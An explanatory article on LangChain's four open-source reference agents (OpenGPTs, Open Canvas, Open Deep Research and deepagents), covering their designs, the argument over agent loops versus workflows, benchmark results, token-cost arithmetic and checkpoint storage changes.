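# LangChain's open-source reference agents: OpenGPTs, Open Canvas, Open Deep Research and deepagents

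## OpenGPTs and Open Canvas, open versions of two OpenAI products

LangChain makes software for building applications on language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Its libraries give programmers parts for building their own applications. Between 2023 and 2025, the company also published four finished systems as open code that others can run, copy and change: OpenGPTs, Open Canvas, Open Deep Research and deepagents.

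A language model only takes in and produces text, so it acts on anything else through tool calls. The program around the model describes some functions to it, such as a web search. The model replies with the name of a function and the values to use, and the program runs the function and passes the result back as text. In an agent, this exchange repeats in a loop, with the model choosing each action after receiving the previous result and choosing when to stop. In a workflow, the programmer sets the path in code, and the program calls the model at fixed points along it. In both cases, everything the model takes into account in one call must fit in its context window. The window of GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, held the equivalent of more than 300 pages, according to OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023).

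LangGraph, an open-source library from LangChain, runs agents and workflows as graphs. Each step is a node, the connections determine which step can follow which, and the library saves the state as it goes. LangSmith is the company's commercial service for recording what an application did at each step and for testing, monitoring and hosting it.

LangChain had commercial reasons to give finished applications away. OpenGPTs included instructions for connecting LangSmith, and LangChain's *OpenGPTs* (2024), a technical account from that January, ended with a sales address for companies that wanted to install the software internally. LangChain also used the project to test its LangGraph library. OpenGPTs ran on an early version for about two months before the library's public launch, and when it needed to save conversations, the team built that feature into LangGraph rather than into OpenGPTs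 alone.

### What OpenAI announced and what LangChain copied

On 6 November 2023 OpenAI announced two products for making specialised assistants. The first was GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that people could make without programming. *Introducing GPTs* (2023) invited users to write instructions for a GPT, add files for it to draw on, switch on abilities such as web search or image-making, and share the result. OpenAI also planned to open a store for GPTs. The second product, the Assistants API, offered much the same to programmers who wanted an assistant inside their own applications. OpenAI stored each conversation on its servers as a "thread" of any length and handled fitting it into the context window. It also supplied tools for running Python code and searching documents. For any other tool, the API returned the name of the function to run and waited for the developer's program to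 send back the result.

LangChain rebuilt both the Assistants API and GPTs within weeks. OpenGPTs imitates the Assistants API, with a simple interface on top as its counterpart to GPTs. The team set out to match OpenAI feature by feature and published a checklist of its progress. Ecosyste.ms' *OpenGPTs*, a page in an index of open-source projects, preserves a copy from May 2024. By then the team had ticked off custom actions, uploaded files, drafts and sharing, but not a marketplace or a tool for making images.

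OpenGPTs gave developers more choice. They could pick from more than 60 models and 100 tools that LangChain's libraries supported, change how the program searched uploaded files, and decide where it stored conversations. Because the code was open, they could also rewrite the bot's logic, which OpenAI did not allow.

### Three ways to answer a question about a file

In the January 2024 version, a user creating a bot first chose one of three "cognitive architectures", LangChain's term for how an application supplies a model with context and orders its steps. Suppose the user wants to upload a sixty-page lease and find out how much notice a tenant must give before moving out.

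An Assistant is a full agent. The program sends the model the question and a list of tools, including one that searches the lease. The model replies with a tool call, perhaps a search for "notice period". The program runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. If the passage on notice only points to a schedule at the back of the lease, the model can search for the schedule. When the model replies without a tool call, the program shows that reply to the user. The team thought this design was the most flexible of the three and the closest to how people work, but it was also the least reliable. LangChain trusted only GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini with it, and warned that even strong models sometimes got it wrong.

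The RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) bot searches exactly once for each message. The program searches the lease, puts the passages it finds into the system message, which holds the standing instructions at the start of the conversation, and then calls the model for an answer. If the search missed the schedule, the answer will be wrong or incomplete, because the program cannot search again before answering. If the tenant then types "thanks", the program needlessly searches the lease again. This hardly matters for a bot whose users always want something looked up, and the simpler sequence worked with many more models.

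A ChatBot makes one call to a model with a system message that its creator chooses. It has no access to the lease and could only offer generalities about leases. LangChain included it because many popular GPTs were little more than a system message. Soon after OpenAI released GPTs, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Exploring GPTs* (Willison, 2023) that they had first seemed to him "a fancy wrapper for standard GPT-4 with some pre-baked prompts", but that with more use he began to see something more in the combination of features.

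The team also tried to run the Assistant on an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, but did not succeed. Even Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, was still "a little unreliable" in the Assistant, where the model had to choose the steps. LangChain therefore offered it only for the RAG bot and the ChatBot, where the code chose the steps and Mixtral worked very well, and asked outside developers for help with the prompts. LangChain gave no failure rates, and these results from early 2024 don't apply to later open models.

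### Messages, checkpoints and saved settings

The Assistant ran on LangChain's MessageGraph, a graph in which each node takes the list of messages so far and returns new messages to append. Chat models fit without conversion because they already take a list of messages and return a message. Tools fit too, because their results become messages. OpenAI's threads had the same form, and the team expected that several agents might one day work together by adding to a shared list. By May 2024, the RAG bot and the ChatBot used a more general graph, whose state can hold any named values, not only messages.

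After each node, LangGraph saved the state of the graph as a checkpoint. A program can use checkpoints to inspect or resume a run, but in January 2024 OpenGPTs used them only to show people their past conversations. Later that year the team changed the checkpoint format to follow LangGraph's. Older conversations stayed in the database but disappeared from the interface, because the new code did not read the table that held them. Anyone who had built on the template and took the update had the same problem.

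Every bot in OpenGPTs runs the same code with its own settings. The programmers made certain fields configurable, including the model, the system message, the tools and the architecture itself. When a user creates a bot, the program stores the chosen values, and it applies them whenever somebody chats with the bot.

### Chase's argument for controlling the architecture

Harrison Chase, LangChain's co-founder and chief executive, published the case for this kind of control on 28 November 2023. Chase (2023), in *OpenAI's Bet on a Cognitive Architecture*, ordered applications by how much the model determines:

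1. A single model call, which determines only the output.
2. A chain of several calls, which still determines only the output.
3. A router, where the model chooses which action to take, such as a tool or a prompt.
4. A state machine, where the model steers between steps, usually in a loop, but only along transitions that the programmer has written into the code.
5. An agent, where the model alone determines what comes next.

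The January version of OpenGPTs covered both ends of this scale. The ChatBot makes a single model call and the RAG bot does little more, while the Assistant is an agent. Chase put GPTs and the Assistants API at the agent end. He was surprised that OpenAI had committed so heavily to that approach, since "by all accounts" such agents were not reliable enough for serious applications.

As evidence, he pointed to systems that did work. GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that writes research reports, generated sub-questions, collected links for each, summarised the links and combined the summaries, without looping back to an earlier step. Sweep.dev, a coding tool, searched a codebase, made a plan, carried it out and then ran a check. It submitted the change for review if the check passed and made a new plan if it failed. Both products produced valuable results, and in both the programmer had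 fixed the possible paths in advance.

In Chase's view, successful agents with a free loop differed from GPTs in how the model got its context. An agent that answers questions from a database, for example, has to know which tables exist. If the developer gives it a tool that lists the tables, the agent *pulls* the context. If the program fetches the list beforehand and writes it into the prompt, the developer *pushes* the context. GPTs mostly relied on pulling. In the more reliable agents that Chase knew, developers pushed a good deal of the context. LangChain's own database agents received the table structure in the system message, and an agent for the scheduling company Cal.com received information about the user. Similarly, in the lease example, the RAG bot has its passages pushed to it, while the Assistant must pull them.

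Chase then argued that companies should own whatever architecture they settle on rather than rent it from OpenAI. Complex agents were so hard to get working that a company that managed it had an edge over its rivals, and for a company selling a coding or customer-support agent, the architecture was the product itself. He thought this made architecture different from electricity in Jeff Bezos's example of early breweries. Some breweries generated their own electricity, which did nothing for the taste of the beer, and those that bought it pulled ahead. OpenAI's architecture was also closed, so developers could not see or adjust how it handled the chat history or searched documents.

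Chase thought OpenAI was betting that the problems of agents would go away with time, and he granted that OpenAI was best placed to make that happen because it controlled the underlying model. OpenAI was more guarded in its own announcement, where it said it expected GPTs to take on real tasks eventually but wanted to move in small steps because of the technical and safety work involved.

Chase based his essay on what LangChain saw among its customers and on a handful of public examples, without measuring anything. His company also sold tools for building custom architectures. His doubts about reliability concerned the models of 2023, and better models could remove them; LangChain itself later returned to the free loop with deepagents. His argument for owning the code is separate and holds whether or not the loop works.

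### Reception and later history of OpenGPTs

In *OpenGPT is an open-source alternative to OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs*, a reviewer for the AI news site The Decoder called the project promising but noted that it lacked a capable image model and doubted that it would ever make OpenAI's product obsolete. The reviewer thought OpenAI was good at making complicated technology easy for a wide public, while OpenGPTs offered more control and perhaps more potential but took more expertise to benefit from. The installation steps support that judgement. Before the first conversation, a developer had to supply a key for at least one model provider and get a Postgres database running, either by hand or with the packaging software Docker.

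OpenGPTs still attracted developers' attention. On 1 May 2024, about six months after LangChain created the repository, Ecosyste.ms recorded 6,123 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and 786 forks (copies that others can develop separately). Sema4.ai, which makes Action Server, a program that lets an agent run Python functions as tools, kept one of those forks. LangChain's README listed Action Server first among the ready-made tools, and the fork included the same text. *OpenGPTs*, a short LangChain changelog notice, reports that the company also worked with "a few enterprise partners" but does not name them. Stars measure attention more than use, and no count of working installations is public.

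Growth slowed soon afterwards. By 29 October 2024, Ecosyste.ms had recorded 6,467 stars and 858 forks for OpenGPTs. The project had gained only 344 stars in six months, and its code had last changed on 6 September. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / langchain-ai/opengpts issues and pull requests* showed that a proposal to make OpenGPTs run on LangGraph Cloud, LangChain's hosting service, was still open after about two months. A later, undated count in SourcePulse's *opengpts* showed 6,742 stars, six of them from the previous thirty days, and the last commit was then eleven months old. LangChain still listed OpenGPTs among its applications in January 2026.

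OpenAI has since withdrawn one of the originals and is about to withdraw the other. It shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026. With its replacement, the Responses API, developers write the tool loop, retries and history trimming in their own application code, according to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*. That moves part of the architecture to where Chase wanted it, although the agent loop remains. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs, which plugins will replace. The change affects every ChatGPT plan, but the detailed dates in OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* apply to Enterprise customers, and those for other plans may differ.

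### Open Canvas

On 3 October 2024 OpenAI announced canvas, a window beside the ChatGPT conversation where the user and the model edit the same text or code. LangChain created the repository for its own version the same day, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Open Canvas*.

OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024) describes training GPT-4o to decide when to open the canvas window and when to edit a passage instead of rewriting the whole document. The model made the right decision about opening the window for 83 percent of writing tasks and 94 percent of coding tasks. LangChain used other companies' models and put such decisions into a workflow. One step uses the user's message to choose whether to write a new document, rewrite the current one, change its style, or just answer in the chat. This description comes from *Test Drive*, a blog post whose author had Open Canvas summarise its own source code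 and found that the summary matched LangChain's diagram well. On Chase's scale, this workflow makes Open Canvas a router, with much less autonomy than a fully autonomous agent.

A further step, which LangChain called the reflection agent, extracts style rules and facts about the user from the conversation and stores them. The program adds them to later prompts, so a writer who prefers short paragraphs doesn't have to ask for them in every session. The early version used an Anthropic model for reflection and an OpenAI model for writing. Users could return to earlier versions of a document, as in OpenAI's canvas, and run common edits with one click. They could also save their own prompts as "quick actions" and start from an existing text instead of a chat, according to the README on GitHub's *Open Canvas* page.

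The Open Canvas repository had 722 stars after two weeks. About ten months after its creation, SourcePulse's *open-canvas* listed 4,838 stars and a last commit from two months earlier. *Test Drive* was written by someone without a ChatGPT subscription, who was glad to have a free hosted version and source code to learn from. Open Canvas and OpenGPTs were both still on LangChain's list of applications in January 2026.

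OpenAI removed canvas from its GPT-5.5 models on 28 May 2026 and kept it on older ones for a limited time, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Text now appears in blocks inside the chat. In *Canvas again*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a screenwriter objected that these blocks get buried as the conversation continues and asked for a workspace that would not disappear with a particular model. The reply gave no timeline for a successor.

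## Open Deep Research and its three designs

A deep research product takes a question, searches the web many times over several minutes and returns a long report with citations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Google all offered one by the time LangChain described its open version in *Open Deep Research* (2025). LangChain's version lets users choose the models and search tools. LangChain created the repository on 20 November 2024, and it had 2,685 stars by early April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. By July 2025 the system was on its third design. The first was a workflow of the kind Chase had favoured in 2023, and the later two gave the model more control over the research process.

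### Sections written in parallel

Lance Martin, the engineer who released the first version in late 2024, later told the project's history in an essay on his website. In 2023 he had found agents frustrating to build because models often failed at tool calls and context windows were small, so he built a workflow instead. One model call, the orchestrator, turned the user's request into a list of report sections. Workers then researched and wrote all the sections at the same time, and the program joined the results.

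Martin had assumed that a model doing research should divide every request into report sections, work on them in parallel to save time, and avoid tool calls because they were unreliable. The last assumption was out of date within months. Models got better at calling tools, and developers were publishing more tools through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models), but the workflow could not use any of them. The fixed division into sections didn't suit every request either. Checking whether a claim is true takes repeated searches on one narrow point, but the workflow would still have produced a list of sections. The reports were also sometimes disjointed because the workers wrote at the same time.

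For the second design, Martin replaced the workflow with several agents that could call tools and plan the research to fit the request. Each sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts for one task) still wrote its own section of the report, so the reports stayed disjointed.

Martin explained the episode with "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, which argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge of the problem. In computer vision, for instance, researchers spent decades hand-designing the features a program should look for, until networks that learned features directly from pixels did better. Martin combined this with advice from Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI, who recommends adding whatever structure current models need and removing it later, before it holds back better models.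 Martin concluded that application developers should know which assumptions about models their design contains, recheck them as models improve, and make them easy to remove. He kept using LangGraph for features such as checkpoints but stuck to its basic nodes and edges, because ready-made agent abstractions can make structure harder to remove.

Tavily's *Building Deep Research* describes a similar experience at the search company, which abandoned its elaborate first research system when the next generation of models arrived and the system's assumptions became bottlenecks. These accounts are developers' recollections, and Martin gives a benchmark score only for his third design, so how much it improved on the first two is unknown.

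### The design of July 2025

In the third version, a run has six steps:

1. **Clarifying question.** A chat model checks whether the request contains enough context and asks the user for more if it doesn't.
2. **Research brief.** A model condenses the conversation, including any example reports the user supplied, into a short brief. The later steps refer to the brief, which saves carrying the whole chat along.
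3. **Supervisor.** An agent reads the brief, decides whether it splits into independent topics and gives each topic to a sub-agent. Its prompt contains rules of thumb for when a single line of research is enough, since users do not want to wait ten minutes for the answer to a simple question.
4. **Parallel research.** Each sub-agent has its own context window and works only on its own topic. It calls search tools, or other tools that the user has connected, in a loop until it stops.
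5. **Clean-up.** The sub-agent makes one more model call to write up its findings with citations, leaving out failed tool calls and irrelevant pages. The supervisor receives only this write-up. If it finds a gap, it can start more sub-agents.
6. **Report.** A single model call writes the whole report from the brief and the collected findings.

This design is still partly a workflow, because the code fixes the order of scoping, research and writing. The model decides how to proceed only during research. The team thought it needed that freedom there because the best way to research a question is hard to know in advance.

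### One agent or several

To argue for sub-agents, LangChain used the example of a request to compare how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind approach AI safety, covering their philosophical frameworks, research priorities and thinking on alignment.

The team's single agent began by sending three queries at once, one on each laboratory's philosophical framework. The search tool returned all the results in one long string. After reading it, the agent sent three more queries on less related subjects: DeepMind and political philosophy, Anthropic and technical alignment problems, and OpenAI's reports about recursive reward modelling, a training method. At every further step, the model had to process material on all three laboratories, although the OpenAI reports didn't help it choose the next query about DeepMind. The team also noticed that a single agent with several topics ran fewer searches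 on each before stopping.

With several agents, the supervisor can assign each laboratory to a different sub-agent. The sub-agent researching DeepMind never receives the pages about OpenAI, and it can follow up on its findings while the other two are still working. LangChain reported that this approach did better in its own evaluations but gave no figures. It also acknowledged the expense, citing Anthropic's estimate that a multi-agent research system used 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for) as an ordinary chat.

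Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had argued against multi-agent systems because sub-agents often fail to communicate effectively. This matters most when their results have to work together. If two sub-agents each build half of an application, one may store dates in a format that the other cannot read. LangChain accepted the objection for writing, since its own reports had been disjointed, but it kept using several agents for research. It now advises using them only for tasks that divide easily.

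That answer works if the topics are independent, but in a comparison they are only partly so. If one sub-agent returns mostly philosophy and another mostly research priorities, the final writer has little to compare. The supervisor then has to detect the mismatch and order more research, because the sub-agents cannot coordinate with each other.

Later evidence suggests that parallel writing can work with enough planning. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which several model calls draft and criticise a detailed plan, parallel researchers each write a section with citations, and an editor revises the assembled draft. The developers tested variants on two benchmarks that check reports against lists of criteria. When a single researcher drafted the entire report from the same plan, the score fell from 48.68 to 45.64 on DeepResearch Bench II and from 79.14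 to 78.49 on ResearchRubrics. Removing only the editor lowered the scores to 48.60 and 78.00. The team did not test LangChain's combination of parallel research and a single writer. Sections written in parallel could still overlap. In a report on portfolio management, two sections described the same study of stock returns in detail, and the editor had to cut one of them down to a cross-reference.

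### The score on DeepResearch Bench

The main public test of LangChain's agent is *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. The researchers sorted 96,147 real queries to a chatbot with web search, found 44,019 that called for deep research, and gave the benchmark the same mix of subjects as those queries. Specialists with doctorates or more than five years' experience then proposed the tasks.

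A language model does the marking. For each task, the judge first decides how much weight to give to comprehensiveness, depth of insight, following instructions and readability, and writes specific criteria under each heading. It then reads the agent's report beside a reference report on the same task and scores both on every criterion. The weighted scores add up to one total per report, and the final score is

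agent's total ÷ (agent's total + reference's total).

A report as good as the reference would therefore score 0.5. The researchers used a reference because judges gave nearly every report high marks when they saw one at a time. The reference reports came from the version of Google's Gemini Deep Research available in April 2025.

On 2 August 2025 LangChain's agent ranked sixth on the leaderboard with a score of 0.4344. This means its reports earned about 77 percent of the Gemini reference reports' total (0.4344 ÷ 0.5656), so if Gemini's averaged 8 points out of 10, LangChain's would have averaged a little over 6. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Tavily's search engine. According to the *DeepResearch Bench* project page, the benchmark's team reproduced and evaluated the agent in collaboration with LangChain's partners, and it was the first open-source framework they had tested. Martin thought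 the result was "not bad for a small open source effort" and close to those of agents that had benefited from reinforcement learning or far larger teams.

In a check on the 50 Chinese tasks, with reports from four agents, the judge preferred the same report of a pair as human experts 71 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 68 percent of the time. That is a good result for an automatic judge, but it also shows that experts often disagree about which report is better, and the check did not cover the English tasks. The score also does not measure whether the cited pages support the text. The program strips out citation formatting before the judge reads a report, and Du and colleagues test the citations separately. On that test OpenAI's product scored 78 percent and Perplexity's 90 percent, although OpenAI's had the higher score for report quality.

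LangChain's agent later improved with a newer model. Onyx, which makes a competing agent, published a leaderboard table that includes its own entry. Onyx led with 54.92 out of 100, and LangChain's agent was eighth with 50.60, using GPT-5 and a search service called Gensee. LangChain's score is just above the level of the Gemini reference reports. The improvement fits Martin's hope that a looser design would benefit from better models, but the search service also changed, so the model may not account for all of it.

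*DeepResearch Bench* reported that the top score had risen to 57.00 by 16 April 2026, achieved by a commercial agent called Xiaoyi DeepResearch. Google was withdrawing the benchmark's judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the maintainers chose GPT-5.5 to replace it in May 2026. The *DeepResearch Bench* migration notice asked teams to resubmit earlier entries if they wanted to stay on the list. LangChain's 2025 scores therefore cannot be compared with scores from the new judge. Using that judge in September 2026, the LongCat developers measured 55.25 for their own system, 54.95 for ChatGPT's deep research product, 53.43 for Claude's and 50.21 for Gemini's.

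The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* also separates the effect of the model from that of the harness, meaning the instructions, tools and code around it. An older LongCat model scored 47.65 on DeepResearch Bench when it researched in a simple loop and then wrote its report directly. The same model scored 53.58 in the new harness, and a newer model scored 55.25 in that harness. So a good deal of structure still helped in 2026. That is compatible with Martin's advice that developers keep revising structure as models change, but it is evidence against taking the bitter lesson as a reason to leave everything to the model.

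### Tavily's objection to the token cost

Tavily criticised how LangChain's agent handles search results. In an ordinary agent loop, the model reads every earlier result again at each step. Suppose each search adds *n* tokens and the agent searches *m* times. The model reads *n* tokens after the first search, 2*n* after the second and *mn* after the last. The total is

*n* + 2*n* + 3*n* + … + *mn* = *nm*(*m* + 1)/2,

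which grows with the square of the number of searches. In its own agent, Tavily condenses each result into a short reflection and carries only the reflections forward. The model then reads each batch of raw text once during the search phase, for a total of *nm*. Dividing the first total by the second gives a saving by a factor of (*m* + 1)/2.

LangChain's clean-up step answers only part of this. It keeps raw pages away from the supervisor and the final writer, but it runs once, after a sub-agent has finished searching. Until then the results pile up in the sub-agent's context window as Tavily describes. Splitting the work among sub-agents helps more, because it makes each loop shorter. In the comparison of the three laboratories, assume 12 searches that return 10,000 tokens each:

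| How the agents search | Tokens read while searching |
|---|---|
| One agent, 12 searches, all results carried forward | 780,000 |
| Three sub-agents, 4 searches each, results carried forward within each | 300,000 |
| Each result read once, as in Tavily's formula | 120,000 |

The formula slightly understates the token use of Tavily's method, because the reflections accumulate too. At 500 tokens each, they would add 33,000 tokens for a single agent with 12 searches. Both designs also reread the collected material at the end, LangChain's in the clean-up calls and Tavily's when it prepares the report. If each rereads everything once, that adds 120,000 tokens to each total, and Tavily's advantage over the three sub-agents shrinks from 60 percent to about 43 percent.

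Tavily claims that its research agent used 66 percent fewer tokens than Open Deep Research. The figure is plausible, since the formula gives that saving at about five searches per agent, but Tavily did not say which tasks or models it had compared. It also has a commercial interest in the claim, because it sells the search service it recommends for keeping results short, and its post invites readers to sign up for the agent. The agent ranked first on DeepResearch Bench on 22 November 2025, so using fewer tokens does not seem to have reduced report quality.

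### Results from other benchmarks

Outside researchers have also tested the agent with GPT-5. *DRBench Pro* (2026) collects scores from several earlier benchmarks. In one of them, LangChain's agent matched the deep research product based on Gemini 2.5 Pro on "Broad", at 59.88. It scored 20.96 to Gemini's 30.76 on "Cov. Wiki", which appears to measure how much of the relevant Wikipedia content a report covers. Only Grok's system scored lower on that measure among the seven tested.

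On LiveResearchBench, a system listed as "Open DR (w. GPT-5)", probably LangChain's, scored 65.3 for coverage and comprehensiveness, while GPT-5 listed by itself scored 83.4. If the system is LangChain's, the extra agents made the reports less complete. This is one measure on one benchmark, but LangChain reported the opposite from its own experiments, in which the single agent researched too little.

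Factual errors are a problem for deep research in general. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked the citations of 14 language models on research tasks. Even the strongest models got only 39 to 77 percent of cited facts right, though more than 94 percent of their links worked and more than 80 percent led to relevant pages. Accuracy fell as the models searched more, which the paper attributes to information overload. LangChain's separate context windows should ease that overload, but its final writer works from the sub-agents' write-ups. If a sub-agent misreads a page during clean-up, the writer has no original text to check the write-up against.

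*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) looked for errors of this kind in three other open research systems, from Nvidia, ModelScope and an independent developer. The researchers ran the systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench and sampled roughly 200 sentences from the output of each agent in these systems. They then calculated each agent's error rate and sorted the errors by type.

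## How deepagents works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. By mid-2025 people were using it for more than code. Harrison Chase wanted to know what made it so general and whether he could reproduce that in a package for other subjects. He wrote the first version of deepagents over a weekend and introduced it in a blog post on 30 July 2025.

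### The same loop with four additions

In *Deep Agents*, Chase (2025) observed that a model calling tools in a loop was both the dominant and the simplest design for agents. He found that agents built with only this loop were "shallow", meaning that they failed to plan and carry out long, complicated tasks. Claude Code, the deep research products and Manus, another agent for long tasks, used the same loop but could handle such tasks. Chase attributed the difference to four additions: a detailed system prompt, a planning tool, sub-agents and a file system. In 2023 he had doubted that an unconstrained loop was reliable enough for serious applications, but in 2025 he kept the loop unconstrained and worked on what went into the model's context window.

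The long system prompt takes up part of the context window on every call, but it gives the model instructions for each tool, and examples of how to act in certain situations, before the model makes its first choice. In the terms of Chase's earlier essay, the developer pushes this context to the model. Chase thought the best agents would be much shallower without such a prompt.

Sub-agents and files both keep text out of the main agent's context window. As in Open Deep Research, a sub-agent reads in its own window and returns only its findings. The model can store notes or search results in files and look them up when needed, instead of rereading them on every call. The agents in a run can share these files, so a sub-agent can save its sources for the main agent to check.

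In Claude Code, the planning tool is a to-do list that, as Chase noted, "doesn't do anything". The model sends a list of tasks, and the program accepts it without running any of them. But the call stays in the conversation, where it can influence the model's later choices. CloudWeGo's *Eino ADK*, the documentation of another project that uses the design, describes how the model writes the list, starts on the first task, then calls the tool again to record its progress. Each update repeats the remaining tasks at the end of the conversation, after any search results that have accumulated. Writing the list also makes the model divide up the request before it starts.

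Chase inferred the importance of the four additions from successful products that shared them, without testing the effect of removing any one. LangChain ran such tests a year later and removed two of the four from the default package. Runkle (2026), in *Deep Agents v0.7*, reports that agents without the to-do list did slightly better and cost less. The tests covered three models and three kinds of task: independent work such as coding, conversations with a simulated user, and questions that required finding information in long texts. Since version 0.7, released in July 2026, developers who want the list have to switch it on.

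The same release emptied the built-in system prompt and shortened the tool descriptions. Together the three changes cut the standard input on a turn from 5,395 tokens to 1,895, according to LangChain's *Changelog*. Anthropic reported that it had also cut more than 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models, with no measurable loss in coding tests.

The cuts fit Lance Martin's advice to remove structure as models improve. LangChain tested the to-do list on newer models, so the results don't show that it was useless in 2025. Runkle still recommends it for weaker models, for interfaces that show users a plan, and for long tasks with many steps. The last exception is large because Chase built deepagents for those tasks, and the announcement gives no separate figures for them.

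### A research request from start to finish

Suppose a tenants' association wants a report on how six cities have restricted holiday lets and what happened to rents afterwards. The developer has given the agent a web search tool and turned on its to-do list. The model might start by listing one task for each city, one for the comparison and one for the report. The program stores the list and marks each task as pending, in progress or completed.

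The model then calls a tool named `task` with an assignment, such as finding out what Barcelona changed and collecting rent figures from before and after. The program starts a sub-agent, which by default receives only the assignment, not the earlier conversation. The sub-agent works on its own and returns a single report. It cannot ask the main agent for clarification, so the assignment has to contain everything that matters, including which years to compare. Developers can instead set up a "forked" sub-agent, which inherits the whole conversation, but its context window then starts out much fuller.

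One of the searches returns a long council study. The program estimates the study's length in tokens by dividing its character count by four, and moves the text to a file if the estimate is above 20,000. The sub-agent can search that file for "rent" and read only the passages around the matches. It then writes its report, and the main agent marks Barcelona as completed and moves on to the next city.

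When the main conversation fills 85 percent of the context window (170,000 tokens in a window of 200,000), deepagents has a model summarise it. The agent continues from the summary, which may leave out a figure that the report needs. Since version 0.4, from February 2026, LangGraph's saved state has also kept the full messages, so a developer can still inspect them. The model can recover the missing figure from a file if an agent saved it there.

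Finally, the model reads back its notes, writes the report and replies without another tool call, which ends the run. Unlike in Open Deep Research, no code fixed this order. The model could have drafted the report first and then looked for gaps, or done all the searching itself.

### Where deepagents sits among LangChain's libraries

LangChain calls deepagents a harness. It sits on top of `create_agent`, the basic agent in the company's main library, which in turn runs on LangGraph. The additions take the form of middleware, code that runs before or after model and tool calls and can change what passes through. One piece of middleware supplies the file tools, for example, and another summarises the history. The company recommends a different layer for each kind of job:

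| Layer | What it supplies | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Graphs of steps, with saved state | The task needs fixed steps, or a tool loop is the wrong shape for it |
| `create_agent` | The basic loop, to which developers add prompts, tools and middleware | A standard agent is enough |
| deepagents | The loop with files, sub-agents and summarising built in | The task is long and open-ended |

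Developers can use any LangGraph graph as a sub-agent in deepagents. A workflow with a fixed path, such as the first Open Deep Research, could then handle one task for an agent that otherwise chooses its own steps.

### Files that outlast a conversation

In the first release, the "file system" was only a set of named texts in the agent's saved state. The agent could keep notes there during a run, but the files belonged to one conversation. If it saved a note that the tenants' association wanted figures adjusted for inflation, it would not have that note in the next conversation.

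Version 0.2, from October 2025, lets developers choose where an agent's files are stored, while the model uses the same tools to read and write them. LangChain's *deepagents 0.2 release for more autonomous agents* lists the agent's state, a LangGraph store that persists across conversations, and the local disk as options, and developers can write a connection to any other database. They can also combine these, for example by keeping working files on the local disk and storing everything under `/memories/` in Amazon's S3 storage service. The same version added the automatic handling of large results and the compression of long histories, according to daily.dev, a news aggregator for programmers.

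### Calling tools from code

Even with long results moved to files, every tool call and its result still pass through the model. To check 30 web pages for a mention of rent controls, the model has to request the pages and read them before it can discard most of them. At 5,000 tokens a page, that is 150,000 tokens.

The code interpreter in version 0.6, from May 2026, lets the model write a short JavaScript program that calls tools directly. In an example from *New in Deep Agents v0.6* (Runkle, 2026), the program fetches a list of pages in parallel and returns 500 characters from each of the first three that contain a certain word. Only those 1,500 characters, or roughly 375 tokens, reach the model. In a second example, the program takes questions from a queue one at a time, gives each to a sub-agent, adds any follow-up question to the queue and stops after at most six reports.

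Code again determines the path, as in a workflow, but the model writes that code for the task at hand. The saving comes with a risk of missing relevant material, because the model never reads what its program discards. For example, a filter for "rent control" would drop a page that uses only the phrase "rent cap", and the result would not show the omission. Anthropic had already offered tool calls from code for its own models, and LangChain's interpreter makes the technique available with any model. LangChain labelled the feature experimental at its release.

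The interpreter is much more limited than a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can run shell commands and install software. Code in the interpreter has no direct access to files, the network or a shell. It can act on the outside world only through tools the developer provides.

### Why checkpoints grew so large

Until version 0.6, the checkpoint that LangGraph saved after each step of a deepagents run contained a full copy of the messages and files so far. If each step adds an amount of data *s*, *N* checkpoints take up *s* + 2*s* + … + *Ns* = *sN*(*N* + 1)/2. This total grows with the square of the number of steps, like the reread search results in Tavily's calculation. A 200-step run that produces 200 units of data takes up 20,100 units of storage.

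Version 0.6 saves only what changed at each step, with a full copy every 50 steps. The full copies make it faster to resume a long run, because the program doesn't have to replay every change since the beginning. In the same example, the program stores full copies of 50, 100, 150 and 200 units and 196 single changes, a total of 696 units, or about 29 times less.

Runkle (2026), in *Delta Channels*, tested the change on a simulated coding session of 200 turns. On each turn the agent wrote two 8-kilobyte files and received a 5-kilobyte search result, and every fifth turn brought a 100-kilobyte result. This adds up to about 8 megabytes, but the old method stored 5.27 gigabytes. The new one stored 129 megabytes, 41 times less. The saving is greater than in the example above because each turn contains several steps. Runkle used a stand-in for the model, which matters little here because storage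 depends on the size of the text, not its quality. However, LangChain chose the sizes, and short sessions save much less. In a lighter test, the saving was sixfold after ten turns.

The periodic full copies still make storage grow with the square of the number of steps, but about 50 times more slowly, which limits the saving to roughly 50x. Reaching the "up to 100x" in LangChain's release announcement would therefore require a longer interval between full copies than the default.

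Versions before 0.6 cannot read the new checkpoints. A team that wants to downgrade after upgrading has to convert its saved conversations with a recovery script or discard them. OpenGPTs users had a similar problem in 2024.

### Skills

An agent with many abilities needs many instructions and tools, and their descriptions take up space in the context window even when the task doesn't need them. In its announcement of a set of skills for coding agents, LangChain (2026) noted that giving agents too many tools had historically made them perform worse.

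A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and, if needed, scripts, templates or reference documents. When the agent starts, it reads only a short description at the top of each instruction file, and it reads the rest when a task needs it. Memory files, which hold lasting preferences such as the one about inflation, are instead in the context window from the start. Skills were introduced in version 0.4.1, according to Pentrel, who added version notes to LangChain's documentation.

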